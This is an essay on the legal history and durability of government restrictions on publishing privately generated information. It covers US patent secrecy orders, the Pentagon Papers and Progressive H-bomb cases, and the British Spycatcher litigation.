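# How well legal restrictions on privately generated information last, compared across countries

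## Kinds of restriction and how their durability can be compared

Laws on government secrecy deal mostly with the government's own information, such as war plans, diplomatic cables and the names of agents. Governments have also tried to stop people from publishing privately generated information, which is information that a person or firm outside government discovered, invented, computed or compiled. The US House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), traced American secrecy rules for inventions to 1917, when Congress allowed the Commissioner of Patents to order inventors to keep their inventions secret in wartime.

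Governments have since used court orders, criminal statutes, export licences and censors for the same purpose. Some of these restrictions collapsed within weeks, and others lasted for decades. Their durability depends a good deal on where the information came from and which legal tool the government chose.

### Four origins of information

Leaked information is generated by the state rather than privately. In the case of the Pentagon Papers, for example, an official copied a classified US history of the Vietnam War and gave it to a newspaper. The comparison includes leaks because the best-known court rulings on publication concern them, and lawyers apply the reasoning in those rulings to cases about privately generated information.

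Under a government contract, a private firm does the work while the government pays and sets the terms. Conductron, a Michigan company, made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 military aircraft, and the Air Force classified the tiles themselves. By 1970 the firm held 27,000 pounds of classified scrap.

Compiled information is assembled from public sources. The best-known example is the H-bomb article that the US magazine *The Progressive* tried to print in 1979. Governments that want to stop a compilation often rely on mosaic theory, the claim that individually public facts can become secret when combined.

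People can make inventions or discoveries independently, without using government files or working under a government contract. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, used advanced mathematics to design a cipher device. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, had the patent office order him to keep it secret.

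Actual cases don't always fit one category. Davida had a grant from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that pays for basic research. Defence contractors do research on their own initiative, and the Pentagon reimburses them indirectly. Such cases raise the question of how much public money makes a private idea the government's. A patent lawyer at the Atomic Energy Commission put a version of that question to Congress in 1951, asking whether a non-exclusive right to use an invention was alone enough to give the government a "property interest" in it. In 1980 the House committee could still find no court that had answered the lawyer's question.

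As a rough rule, the less the government contributed to producing information, the weaker its legal claim to restrict it. This is partly a matter of consent. An official or contractor has agreed to secrecy, usually in writing, and is paid a salary or fee. An outside inventor has promised nothing, so the government can't dismiss her, withdraw her clearance or sue her for breach. Restricting a private invention, unlike restricting a government file, also takes something from its owner. The House committee analysed such restrictions on private inventions as a kind of eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. Finally, forbidding a person to publish her own work intrudes more on free speech than forbidding a clerk to hand out his employer's papers.

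A restriction can also fail in practice because someone else can discover the same information. A US Senate committee conceded this in 1946 even about the government's own atomic secrets, since "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over."

In the United States, whether information can be classified depends largely on the government's interest in it. President Carter's 1978 executive order barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The bar did not apply if the research drew on classified information that the researcher had already seen. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 limits classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The Code of Federal Regulations, the compilation of US agency rules, still cited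 that order in the summer of 2026. The patent statute makes a similar but milder distinction. To have an invention kept secret, an agency head need only believe that disclosure *might* harm national security if the government has a property interest in the invention, but must believe that disclosure *would* do so if it has none.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act created Restricted Data, a category of nuclear weapons information that the government treats as secret from creation, whoever produces it. The rationale is that a bomb design is as dangerous from a hobbyist as from a weapons laboratory. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data) allows the Energy Department to classify information that private people generated without any government contract, but under a stricter procedure. A departmental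 director can classify new nuclear information from government work, whereas private work requires a personal, written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy. The department must then announce in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, that it has made such a decision, but it need not reveal any details.

### The basic legal vocabulary

Five terms recur in every country, under various local names.

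| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior restraint | A legal order or licensing rule that forbids publication before it happens. | A ministry forbids a journal to run an article in its next issue. |
| Subsequent punishment | Criminal or civil penalties that follow publication. | A court fines the journal after the article has appeared. |
| Injunction | A court order to do or refrain from something. Anyone who disobeys it faces penalties for contempt of court. | A judge orders a publisher to hold back a memoir. |
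| Licence | Official permission that a person must obtain before doing something the law otherwise forbids. | A company applies to the government before sending encryption code abroad. |
| Secrecy offence | A crime, set out in a statute, of disclosing or obtaining protected information. | An American who publishes classified details of US codes risks up to ten years in prison. |

The terms overlap. An injunction against publishing is a prior restraint, and Mayton's *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process* observed that American doctrine rules out such injunctions except in limited circumstances. A licensing rule can also be a prior restraint. FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* recounts how the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing scheme and set conditions for any later one: the government must carry the burden of proof in court, the restraint may last only for a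 specified brief period, and a judge must be able to review it promptly. A secrecy order, which bars an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application, combines a prior restraint with a secrecy offence, because an inventor who wilfully disobeys it commits a crime.

In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court reserved the term "prior restraint" for administrative and judicial orders that forbid a communication before it takes place. Alexander had forfeited property after a racketeering conviction and argued that the forfeiture restrained his future speech. The courts classed the forfeiture as punishment for past crimes. The law firm Bennett & Bennett questioned this distinction in *how is a criminal law not a prior restraint* (2018). It pointed out that a criminal statute aimed at the content of speech also forbids that speech in advance, and asked why a legislature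 should be free to do by statute what an official may not do by order.

Prior restraints and punishments after publication differ in durability. A prior restraint keeps information secret if people obey it, but it is also easier to challenge in an American court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) summarises the law as a presumption against such restraints, which the government can overcome only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Punishment works by deterrence, so a publisher who is willing to go to prison can still release the information, and punishing them does not make it secret again.

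### Four tests of durability

Restrictions can be compared by **whether they survive in court**. A court can uphold a restriction or strike it down, but very often no court ever reviews it, and such a restriction can't be counted as having survived a challenge. When the House committee reported in 1980, no secrecy order had ever gone before a judge for a ruling on whether it was justified, and no court had tested the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 against the First Amendment, the free speech clause of the US Constitution.

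One test of a restriction's durability is whether the information stays unpublished. Official status is a poor guide to this, because published information can remain legally secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* rules, an unauthorised release does not automatically declassify anything, and people with access to nuclear secrets must not confirm that what they see in print is accurate. The test therefore depends on what people could read, in any country, and when.

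A restriction's duration is measured from the date it takes effect until the information is published, the government loses in court, or the government gives up. These endpoints can be years apart, and an order can remain in force after the reason for it has gone. The Air Force declassified Conductron's tiles in September 1970, partly because the state of the art had advanced, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975. Counting those last four and a half years as successful secrecy would overstate how long the restriction worked.

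Restrictions differ in whom they bind. An injunction may bind one newspaper or everyone who knows about it. The order against Davida covered him, a graduate student, the university foundation that had applied for the patent, and everyone else who knew about the device. It could not cover a mathematician abroad who had the same idea. A restriction that binds all citizens and no foreigners may work for a factory process that only domestic firms could use, but be nearly useless for a formula.

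A restriction can easily pass one test of durability and fail another. Suppose an engineer in Ohio works out the routes of US submarines from tide tables and commercial satellite pictures. A magazine prepares to print her article, the government sues, and a judge forbids publication. The magazine loses every appeal. Three weeks after the first order, a newspaper in Oslo prints the full text, which her co-author had sent there before the lawsuit began. The injunction is lawful and still binds the magazine, but its readers can now easily find the article online. The restriction therefore holds up in court but fails to prevent publication. It was effective for only three weeks, and it binds one magazine in one country. Something similar happened in Britain with *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that British newspapers could not report on freely while Americans were buying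 the book.

Suppose the engineer's brother designs an underwater microphone, applies for a patent and receives a secrecy order. He takes a job in another field and never challenges the order, which officials renew every year for forty years. The order scores very well on duration and, as far as anyone knows, on keeping the design out of print. But nobody can say whether it was ever lawful, because no court ruled on it. If he had sued in the second year, a judge might have struck it down, or might have upheld it in terms that strengthened every later order.

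### The selection problem

Every history of censorship would include the sister's injunction, but none would include her brother's order. Restrictions that work tend to stay unknown, so the famous cases over-represent failures. Because of this selection problem, anyone who reasons from the famous cases alone will conclude that secrecy never lasts.

In one success that later came to light, physicists in the United States voluntarily held back several papers on nuclear fission in 1940. One of the papers reported a measurement showing that carbon, in the form of graphite, would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher quote a historical study of classification from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which concluded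 that the German programme might have gone quite differently had its scientists seen the American result. That conclusion can't be tested, but only someone with both sides' records could recognise the success, and such records usually take decades to open, if they open at all.

The same silence failed in the Soviet Union. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov looked through American and British journals and found nothing on fission, and the leading physicists were no longer publishing. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. The House Committee on Government Operations took this account from the historian David Holloway. Withholding the papers kept their contents secret but revealed that the research was important, so whether the secrecy "worked" depends on whether one asks about Germany or the Soviet Union.

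Governments add to the distortion by choosing which cases to let reach a ruling. Patent office records from 1958 to 1980 showed three appeals to the Department of Commerce against secrecy orders, and in all three the order ended before the Secretary decided. Davida received his order in April 1978, newspapers reported it, and the government had withdrawn it by mid-June. An official who expects to lose or fears publicity can drop one order and keep the rest in force. Prosecutors also have a reason to avoid trial because, as Mark and Scher explain, proving in open court that someone disclosed a secret may mean disclosing more of it. Officials therefore often handle leaks administratively or informally, which is one reason so few courts have ruled on whether the government may classify research.

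Only a small share of secrecy orders ever led to a dispute that an outsider could study. The military's patent board requested more than 41,000 orders in its first 40 years, while the Defense Department counted 29 claims for compensation since 1945. Most of the orders covered inventions in which the government already had a stake, so the total overstates how many private inventors were silenced.

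A secrecy order that was never challenged and has no known leak has not necessarily succeeded. Some orders last because nobody wanted the information. Others may have kept an American inventor silent for thirty years while a foreign laboratory used the same idea in secret. The public record often isn't enough to distinguish these cases from effective secrecy.

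## American court orders against publication: the Pentagon Papers and the Progressive case

Injunctions leave a much fuller record than secrecy orders, because judges have to give reasons and newspapers report on attempts to block publication. Most of the law comes from two American disputes. One was over the Pentagon Papers, a leaked government history, and the other was over an article on the hydrogen bomb by a freelance writer who had never worked for the government's weapons programme. Both depended on an exception to the rule against blocking publication in advance, which the Supreme Court had outlined in a 1931 case about a Minneapolis scandal sheet.

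### *Near v. Minnesota* and the troopship exception

A Minnesota law of 1925 let officials ask a judge to shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In November 1927 the county attorney used it against the *Saturday Press*, which over nine issues had accused the police chief of working with gangsters and the mayor of inefficiency. A judge ordered the paper to stop. Its owner, Near, could resume the campaign only by persuading a court that his charges were true and that he had good motives for printing them. He could be jailed for a year if he defied the order.

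In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down as "the essence of censorship". The vote was 5–4, according to Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms*. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent prior restraints, and that people wronged by a newspaper could sue for libel after publication. Near won three and a half years after the first order against him.

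Hughes added that the protection had limits. In wartime, he wrote, no one would question that a government might stop a newspaper from printing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops." He also listed obscenity and incitement to violence as exceptions. None of these applied to Near, so the passage was dictum, a remark that the decision didn't need. Dictum doesn't strictly bind later courts, but judges have relied on this passage ever since.

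The troopship example strongly favours censorship. An enemy who reads the sailing date can sink the ship within days, and the deaths are irreversible. The secret also belongs to the government, consists of a single fact, and stops mattering when the ship docks. An engineering idea that a private person has worked out has none of these last three features.

### Fifteen days in June 1971

The Pentagon Papers were a 47-volume study of American policy in Vietnam. The Defense Department had made only fifteen copies. Daniel Ellsberg, who had helped write the study, photocopied it and gave it to the *New York Times*. *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick 2019) describes what followed.

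| Date in 1971 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 June | The *Times* prints its first article. |
| 14 June | The Justice Department sues the *Times*. |
| 15 June | Judge Murray Gurfein temporarily stops the series after three articles. |
| 18 June | The *Washington Post* begins its own series. Judge Gerhard Gesell refuses to stop it. |
| 19 June | Gurfein refuses a longer injunction but leaves the temporary order in force during the appeal. An appeals panel in Washington restrains the *Post*, 2–1. |
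| 21 June | Gesell refuses the government again. |
| 23 June | The New York appeals court sends the *Times* case back for more hearings, 5–3. The Washington appeals court sides with the *Post*, 7–2. |
| 25–26 June | The Supreme Court takes both cases and hears argument the next day. |
| 30 June | The Supreme Court rules for the newspapers, 6–3. |

The *Times* therefore published nothing from the study for fifteen days. Ellsberg, in hiding, used the time to get copies to other news outlets, so the orders delayed two newspapers but did not stop the study from spreading.

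In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held only that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. The Court did not explain what would have been enough in its unsigned opinion, which is a few short paragraphs long, so lawyers have to look for an answer in the nine separate opinions.

Justices Black and Douglas rejected any such restraint on the press. Justice Brennan would have allowed one, even for a few days, only if the government proved that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a transport ship at sea. Justice Marshall objected that Congress had twice declined to give the President the power he was claiming. The three dissenters, Chief Justice Burger and Justices Harlan and Blackmun, thought the courts had been rushed and the government deserved more time.

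The other two justices in the majority, Stewart and White, joined each other's opinions. Their votes matter most for future cases because, if the government had satisfied both, it could probably have won 5–4 with the three dissenters.

Stewart thought the government was right that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted against it because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The word "surely" excludes a forecast that harm might follow. "Direct" and "immediate" make it hard to rely on a long chain of events that depends on other people acting first, and "irreparable" excludes harm that diplomacy or money could put right.

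White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he found the government's case too weak, "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". That left open the possibility of an injunction if Congress authorized one. The government had relied on the President's inherent powers because the Espionage Act provides for criminal penalties, which White thought might still be available, but not injunctions. Stewart wrote that if Congress passed a law expressly allowing injunctions, courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional. One such law already existed. Marshall had listed sections of the Atomic Energy Act in a footnote on statutes that protect secrets, and the government relied on that Act when it returned to court eight years later.

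### Howard Morland's article

*The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned Howard Morland to write about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He read what physicists and officials had published, toured weapons plants, interviewed people who worked on the bomb, and guessed the rest. He finished the article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It," in February 1979. He argued that secrecy kept ordinary citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons while hiding little from foreign governments.

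On 27 February the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, had a copy of the article delivered to the Department of Energy with a letter asking officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer told officials that the magazine would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day. There might have been no case if Day had not asked for a fact-check, because, as White had observed in 1971, publication normally happens before officials have any chance to object.

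The government's claim rested on three provisions of the Atomic Energy Act:

- The definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Only data that officials have declassified or removed fall outside it.
- Section 2274(b) makes it a crime to disclose such data with reason to believe that they will be used to injure the United States or to give an advantage to any foreign nation.
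- Section 2280 lets the government ask a court to stop a violation before it happens.

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data makes no exception for data that private people produce, which is why people call the doctrine "born secret". Officials accepted that some of the facts in Howard Morland's article for The Progressive were already public, so they also relied on mosaic theory, which holds that public facts can reveal a secret when combined.

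### The affidavits and the offer of mediation

The first judge stepped aside, and the case went to Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee. He issued a temporary order on 9 March and then took written evidence. The Secretary of State swore that publication would spread thermonuclear weapons and "irreparably impair the national security of the United States", and the Secretary of Defense swore to much the same. The most important scientific witness was Hans Bethe, a Nobel prizewinner who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. He did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew the design described in the manuscript.

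On the other side, according to one of the affidavits that the magazine printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a scientist could work out everything in the article from well-known physical principles. Theodore Postol, a physicist who gave evidence for the defence, used an old article by Bethe as one of his public sources. He later co-wrote a book on the case, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). Erwin Knoll, the editor, swore that publication would benefit the country by showing that its security did not depend on secrecy.

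Warren declined to appoint his own panel of experts because he thought they would only add to the conflicting opinions. He would have preferred not to rule at all. On 26 March he offered the parties a panel of five mediators, an idea from the Federation of American Scientists, which had urged an out-of-court settlement. The panel would have included two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair, and would have had ten days to negotiate specific deletions. The magazine's lawyer replied that its First Amendment rights were not negotiable, according to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren said he was disappointed and issued the injunction that afternoon.

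### Judge Warren's reasoning

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) began from the heavy presumption against prior restraint, then found as a fact that the article contained unpublished concepts vital to the bomb. He conceded that some of its contents were public, but said Morland had needed skill to tell the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones. He compared Morland to the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, though other readers had learned nothing from the same picture.

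Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a bomb takes heavy industry and a large team of scientists. He noted that in the late 1930s French physicists had left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of their equations, and that no one else had spotted the omission for about a year. He also doubted that the secret was easy to find, since only five countries had a hydrogen bomb twenty-six years after the first American one.

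The judge in the Progressive case distinguished the Pentagon Papers on three grounds. They were historical documents between three and twenty years old, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no statute had authorised an injunction, whereas one did in the Progressive case. He also held that the danger would have justified the order even without the statute.

Warren's best-remembered argument concerned what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously injure free speech, but a later court could correct the mistake, whereas wrongly letting it publish might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. He also saw no plausible reason why readers needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He therefore treated the article as the modern equivalent of a troopship's sailing date.

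Warren's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Stewart's test, which he said he was applying. He found that publication could let a country move faster towards the bomb and could materially reduce the time that some countries needed to build it. He then concluded that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, without explaining how he got from "could" to "would". A foreign government would have had to read the article, decide to build the bomb, and spend years and a fortune doing so before any such damage occurred. Warren was weighing a small chance of an enormous loss against a certain but smaller one. That is a sensible way to think about catastrophes, but it isn't the test Stewart wrote, and Brennan had explicitly rejected restraints based on "surmise or conjecture".

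### The reports on the open shelves

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two government reports on thermonuclear weapons, UCRL-4725 and UCRL-5280, in the public section of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials had declassified both by mistake, and for several years any visitor could have read them. The government took them off the shelves, and on 11 June it conceded in a joint statement with the defendants that UCRL-5280 revealed all three of the concepts it had been calling the essential secret of the bomb.

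The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, citing the reports and also articles in *Fusion* magazine and the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, one of which had suggested that soft X-rays might compress the bomb's fuel. Warren refused on 15 June. He applied a test from an earlier appeals court decision, under which classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure, and held that release through a clerical error did not count. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports. He thought the press articles were too vague and speculative to matter, whereas Morland had described all three concepts accurately and together.

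The test borrowed from *Knopf v. Colby* (1975) fits badly, because that case concerned a book by a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement. Stopping an insider from confirming what outsiders merely suspect makes some sense, since readers believe insiders. Morland was an outsider, and the accuracy of his account was in doubt until the government confirmed it by suing. Warren's June order, as printed in the law reports, even names the three concepts: separate stages, compression and radiation coupling.

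### Hansen's letter and the end of the order

The appeal moved slowly, partly because of the defendants' own choices. They took almost three months to file their main brief and only then asked the appeals court to hurry. A judge there largely refused and left the hearing set for 10 September. The defendants then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to order an earlier hearing. In *Morland v. Sprecher*, decided on 2 July 1979, the Court refused because they had effectively given up any right to a faster appeal by not claiming it sooner.

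Meanwhile, other people were working on the same problem, including Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in Mountain View, California, who collected public material on nuclear weapons. He wrote a long letter to Senator Charles Percy giving his own account of how the hydrogen bomb works. The injunction covered the magazine, its staff and Morland, but not Hansen. He sent copies of the letter to several newspapers, and on 16 September the *Press Connection*, a small daily in Madison, printed it. The next day the government announced that it was dropping the case.

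Officials suspected that weapons scientists had been leaking. A newspaper report, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, describes their concern that some of the government's secret court filings were more sensitive than Morland's article. The government wanted the judge to protect these filings even as the case ended, because it had needed to include more dangerous material in them to prove that the article was dangerous.

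The restraint had lasted from 9 March to 17 September, a little over six months. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

On 1 October 1979, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* in a one-word decision. The government had abandoned the injunction, so the judges had nothing left to decide, and no appeals court ruled on "born secret". The Progressive believed afterwards that it would have won and that the government withdrew to avoid losing. The magazine may be right, but Hansen's letter was reason enough to withdraw, since it had made an order against one magazine pointless. The press also had something to gain from the lack of a ruling, as Warren had noticed in March that many journalists feared an appellate decision for the government would do lasting damage to the press.

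### Is "born secret" constitutional?

To defend an injunction against a private author under the doctrine, the government has to establish each of the following:

1. The Constitution allows a prior restraint on information whose publication would do harm comparable to the sinking of a troopship.
2. Congress may define a class of such information in advance and authorise judges to stop its publication.
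3. Bomb designs belong in that class whoever worked them out.
4. Suppressing them costs public debate very little.
5. A court order would actually keep them from foreign governments.

Black and Douglas would have rejected the troopship exception, but the Court has never adopted their view. A narrower objection is that Hughes was writing about wartime. Warren answered that a nuclear war might begin without warning, so waiting for a declaration of war made no sense. Brennan had come close to granting this in 1971, when he was willing to assume that a government might suppress, in peacetime, information that "would set in motion a nuclear holocaust".

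The role of Congress is more contentious. A statute answers the complaint that the President was making law on his own, but it can't settle the free speech question, because the First Amendment limits Congress itself. White had also asked for an "appropriately limited" authorisation, and the Act's definition is very broad, covering civilian reactors as well as bombs. Defenders reply that the government must also show that the author had reason to expect injury to the United States or advantage to a foreign nation. This requirement narrows the Act less than it seems to, since "advantage to any foreign nation" could include helping Canada build a better power station. Warren found the statute neither vague nor overbroad "as applied to this case", which leaves open whether it would be so if applied to an engineer writing about civilian reactors.

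The central dispute about privately generated information is whether a design's origin matters. The doctrine is logical if only the design's danger matters. But an outsider never agreed to secrecy and can't readily find out what is secret, because the guides officials use to classify weapons data are often classified too. Defenders reply that the phrase "reason to believe" protects anyone who comes across a secret innocently, and that officials had telephoned *The Progressive* with a warning on 1 March. These safeguards work tolerably well once the government knows about a manuscript, but they don't help a physicist who wonders whether she may discuss her own calculation with a colleague.

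Warren was right that voters can debate arms control without knowing how radiation behaves inside a bomb casing. But Morland claimed that the secrecy was a sham, and he could prove it only by revealing the secret. If the magazine had only asserted this, readers would have had to trust the magazine over the Secretary of Defense to believe it.

The claim that failed in practice was that an injunction would work. In 1971 Marshall had cited an old rule that a court should not issue an injunction that would achieve nothing. By June 1979 an accurate account had been on a public shelf for years, and by September a programmer with no access to secrets had written another. Perhaps no foreign government learned anything useful from either account, but nobody could show that the injunction was the reason.

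Warren did not need the full doctrine. If information about bomb design is secret from birth, a judge only has to ask whether an article contains any, but Warren also compared the article with the public literature and made his own findings about harm. His ruling is therefore decent authority for stopping one specific and dangerous text after a hearing, but much weaker authority for the claim that the government controls a private person's ideas about physics from the moment she has them.

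### The ruling since 1979

Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent for judicial decisions on classification. It is a weak precedent, because a trial court's ruling binds no other judge and the government gave up this preliminary order before an appeals court could review it. No known appellate decision in the 47 years since has upheld the "born secret" doctrine or struck it down.

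The Energy Department still claims authority over privately generated nuclear information in its regulations, but Justice Stewart's phrase from the Pentagon Papers case has had more lasting influence than Judge Warren's reasoning in the Progressive case. Mark and Scher expect courts to use Stewart's phrase as the test for any scheme to classify AI research, even though they consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable model for one.

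## Injunctions after publication abroad or online: Spycatcher and later cases

Judge Warren's injunction did not cover Charles Hansen, so he could publish his account of the hydrogen bomb. English judges, by contrast, ruled on 15 July 1987 that an injunction against two newspapers could in effect bind the whole British press. But the book at issue, *Spycatcher*, had gone on sale across the United States two days earlier.

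### Breach of confidence

The Official Secrets Acts let British prosecutors punish a disclosure after it happened. To stop one beforehand, the government relied on breach of confidence, a civil action that judges had developed mostly for private disputes. In 1849 Prince Albert used it against a publisher who had obtained copies of etchings that he and Queen Victoria had made for themselves. The usual test comes from a 1968 dispute over a moped engine. A claimant must show that:

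1. the information was confidential, and so not already public knowledge;
2. the defendant received it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it secret; and
3. the defendant used or disclosed it without permission.

The duty to keep information secret also binds anyone else who holds it and knows it is confidential, according to *Attorney General v Observer Ltd and ors* (1990), the final *Spycatcher* ruling by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The duty ends if the information becomes generally available, or if the public has a stronger interest in knowing it. Unlike a company suing over its trade secrets, a government must also show that disclosure has damaged the public interest or is likely to.

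Every claim for breach of confidence depends on someone having accepted a duty of secrecy. An outsider who works out a weapon design from library books has received nothing in confidence. If Howard Morland had written his article in England, the government would probably have had to show that one of the people he interviewed had broken such a duty, and that Morland knew it.

Where there was an insider, though, the government could act fast. An interim injunction lasts until trial. To get one in the 1980s, a claimant needed only an arguable case and a judge who thought that delay would hurt the newspaper less than publication would hurt the claimant. So the government could stop a newspaper from publishing the material for a year or more without proving its case.

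### An order against two newspapers

Peter Wright worked for MI5, Britain's domestic security service, from 1955 to 1976. In his memoir he described the bugging of foreign embassies and a plot by MI5 officers against the Labour prime minister Harold Wilson, and claimed that either a former head of MI5 or his deputy had been a Soviet agent. In 1985 Britain's Attorney General, the government's chief legal officer, sued Wright and his Australian publisher, Heinemann, in New South Wales. They promised to publish nothing before the trial.

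In June 1986 the *Observer* and the *Guardian* summarised some of Wright's allegations in articles about the coming trial. A judge stopped them on 27 June. On 11 July another judge, Millett, barred both papers until trial from publishing anything Wright had learned in MI5. He made exceptions for material in earlier books by the journalist Chapman Pincher and anything disclosed in open court in Australia.

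On 27 April 1987 the *Independent*, which Millett's order did not name, filled almost its whole front page with Wright's allegations. Two London evening papers copied the story the same day. The Attorney General accused the *Independent* of contempt of court. One judge rejected the accusation on 7 May because the paper had not been a party to the case, but the Court of Appeal disagreed on 15 July. The interim injunction was meant to preserve secrecy until a court could decide who was right. In the Court of Appeal's view, an outsider who deliberately destroyed that secrecy interfered with the court's work, even if the order was not addressed to him.

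In the House of Lords' decision in *Attorney General v Guardian Newspapers Ltd (No.1)* (1987), Lord Bridge said that Millett's order now operated "as a universal ban on any publication within the jurisdiction". The Lords upheld the principle in 1991. American federal injunctions generally bind only the parties and people acting in concert with them.

### The American edition

Viking Penguin, an American subsidiary of a British publisher, announced in May 1987 that it would publish *Spycatcher*. The government's lawyers wrote to the British parent company, which refused to intervene. The government did not sue in the United States because it had been advised that no American court would stop the book.

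Andrew Neil, editor of the *Sunday Times*, bought the British serial rights for $150,000 and planned to start publishing extracts the day before the book's American launch. To avoid an injunction, he left them out of the first 76,000 copies, which officials would see on Saturday night, and put them in the next 1.25 million. The book reached American shops on 13 July. Three days later the Attorney General obtained an injunction against the *Sunday Times* too, as he recalled in Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament.

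The *Guardian* and the *Observer* asked the courts to lift the original order. Browne-Wilkinson, the first judge to hear them, agreed, saying that the law could be "justifiably accused of being an ass" if it ignored the American edition. The Court of Appeal reversed him but allowed the papers to summarise the allegations "in very general terms", a formula that all sides later considered unworkable. On 30 July the Lords voted 3–2 to restore the full ban until trial. They also removed the exception for Australian court proceedings, although the government had not asked for this.

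Lord Brandon, in the majority, compared two possible mistakes. If the judges lifted the order and the government later won at trial, there would be nothing left to protect. If they kept it and the newspapers won, the papers would only have lost time, and Wright was writing about events many years old. Judge Warren had argued much the same about the H-bomb article. Lord Brandon admitted that most of the damage to MI5 could not be undone. The remaining reason for the order was deterrence, since other officers might be less tempted to write memoirs if they could not sell them in Britain.

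Lord Bridge replied that the government's case would be no stronger at trial than it was that day, and that an interim injunction was absurd if the government had no hope of a permanent one. He also thought it fanciful that an officer who was ready to go into exile and forfeit his profits would give up because British newspapers couldn't quote him. Lord Bridge was more convincing, because Lord Brandon's comparison favours the government whenever its case is arguable, even if almost nothing remains secret, and treats a year of public silence as a minor harm.

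By the end of October 1987 Viking had printed 715,000 copies of *Spycatcher* and sold nearly all of them, and the book had spent nine weeks at the top of the *New York Times* bestseller list. Its Canadian publisher had printed over 100,000. Heinemann printed 145,000 in Australia, where the book went on sale in October, and sent 80,000 to the Netherlands. Danish radio broadcast a reading of about ten pages in English, which listeners in Britain could hear.

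Britons could also buy *Spycatcher* by post. Two American bookshops alone had sent about 1,200 copies to England by the end of October, and the *Observer* reported Heinemann's estimate that 10,000 a week were arriving. Scott, the trial judge, would say only that several thousand had arrived in all. The government warned British booksellers and libraries not to supply the book but never banned imports because, Lord Brandon explained, it did not think a ban would work.

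Scott ruled against the government in December 1987, and the Lords dismissed its final appeal on 13 October 1988. Worldwide publication had destroyed the secrecy that a permanent injunction would have protected. The government won some lesser points: MI5 officers owed a lifelong duty of confidence, and the *Sunday Times* had to hand over its profits from the first extract, printed before the American launch. The Attorney General stressed in Hansard (1988) that the Lords had refused the injunctions solely because of publication abroad.

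The order against the *Guardian* and the *Observer* lasted two years and three months, but it kept the full book from the public for only one year. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights found fault with the ban for the period after the book was published in the United States. Even the one year overstates how long the order kept Wright's claims secret, because Pincher had published most of the important ones in 1981 and 1984. Officials had the manuscript of the 1981 book about six weeks before publication and did nothing, though an intermediary had offered to stop the publisher. Scott called their reasons for not acting "shallow and unconvincing".

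### Foreign courts and foreign secrets

In Australia the British government lost at every stage. The trial judge dismissed its claim in March 1987, and a New South Wales appeal court upheld that decision in September. In June 1988 the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, ruled that the claim was unenforceable whatever its merits. Courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's taxes or enforce its criminal law, and the judges applied the same approach to Britain's interest in protecting its intelligence service. On this reasoning, Britain would have lost even if *Spycatcher* had contained only unpublished and dangerous secrets.

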